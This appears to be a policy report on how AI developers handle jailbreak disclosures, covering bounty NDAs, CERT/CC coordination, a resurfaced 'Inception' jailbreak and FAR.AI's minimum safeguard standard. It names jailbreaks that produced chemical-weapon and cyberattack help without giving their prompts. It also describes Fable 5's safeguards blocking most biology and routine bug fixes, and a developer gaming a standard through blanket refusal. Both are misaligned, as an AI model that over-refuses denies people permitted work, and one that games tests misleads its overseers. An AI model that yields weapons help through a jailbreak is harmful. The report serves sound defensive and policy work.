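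A company can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that most developers make it needlessly hard to report jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, Grok's developer, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

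According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered specific ways to report jailbreaks as of August. Both ran bounty programmes that pay for successful jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement that stays in force after the company has fixed the problem. The terms don't make clear whether a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

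Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work by several kinds of specialist, so it prefers that users report them with the buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but has nowhere to describe the method that produced it. They also reject Google's reasoning, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

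Both positions have some support. In 2025 government testers found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic didn't think it could simply patch. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the company restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead. But training the classifier that blocks Amazon's method took less than three weeks. A slow fix is a poor reason to reject a report, since a company can watch for the method or restrict a tool while it works on the repair.

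The secrecy is needed because a working method for getting weapons advice could do harm if its finder published it before the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but let researchers warn governments and other affected companies immediately, and describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and publish how long each took to respond. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so he knows the problem first-hand and might also benefit if outside testers had a larger role.

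The model for this is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. In 2025 it published a notice about jailbreak methods, including one called Inception, that worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and several other services. CERT/CC considered each method low in severity on its own and said that various companies had changed their services to prevent them.

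That repair may not have lasted. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, relays a complaint from a researcher who had worked with CERT staff and told Anthropic about two jailbreaks in Claude. Anthropic marked both as resolved, but when the researcher later retried one of them, Inception, with the same prompts, Claude was still vulnerable. The researcher says Anthropic didn't answer messages about it. This is one person's account, and a jailbreak fixed in one model can work again in the next. But resending old prompts to each new version is one of the easiest tests a developer can run, so if the account is right, Anthropic either didn't run it or didn't act on the result.

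Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anybody can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies, though the programme doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension, and note that Anthropic hasn't extended the same terms to jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

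### Whether to require a minimum

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard in July. The standard defines attacks that every leading model should withstand, all of which some developers already defend against in public services. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments could make meeting the standard a condition of public contracts and use it to decide which models need the closest testing.

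The argument for requiring safeguards is that a criminal refused by one chatbot can try another, so good safeguards at two companies give the public limited protection unless other companies match them. FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found has a known defence. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of its attacks, so it is hard to argue that the standard is technically out of reach. Gleave has no faith in voluntary commitments and wants outside regulation. Anthropic also wants strong rules that apply equally to all leading developers, though a company that already meets the standard has less to lose from such rules than one that doesn't.

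People who worry about over-restriction can point to Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked most biology at launch and became stricter for programmers after a report about routine bug fixing. FAR.AI's test is much less sensitive than the order of 12 June, because it counts only methods that work on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model wouldn't fail it because of one prompt that gets the model to fix code. However, if a standard measures only successful attacks, a developer could pass the biology part by making its model refuse to discuss biology at all. Regulators could prevent this by also limiting how many harmless requests a model may refuse, including requests from working scientists.

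The other objection is that a minimum standard for hosted chatbots would send criminals to open-weight models. Davies's team at AISI found these about 15 times as easy to compromise as closed models, according to the summary of the talk, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks in the first place. FAR.AI itself reasons that security depends on the weakest model people can reach. If so, bringing Grok and Gemini up to Claude's level would still leave downloadable models as the weakest.

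This objection is strong for simple fraud but weaker for misuse that requires the best closed models. Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A minimum standard would keep that kind of help out of reach until open-weight models catch up. Even a delay of a few months helps if vaccine makers and software companies use it, and the added cost should be small for developers that already have such safeguards.

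A model could pass the test and still be insecure, because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Developers could also train their models specifically on the listed attacks, although FAR.AI held some attacks back and plans to raise the standard over time. A regulator would therefore do better to act on failures than to treat a pass as permission to release a model. On that basis, the models that needed attention in July were Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the only public chatbot that the June order took offline was Fable 5, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it after its return.
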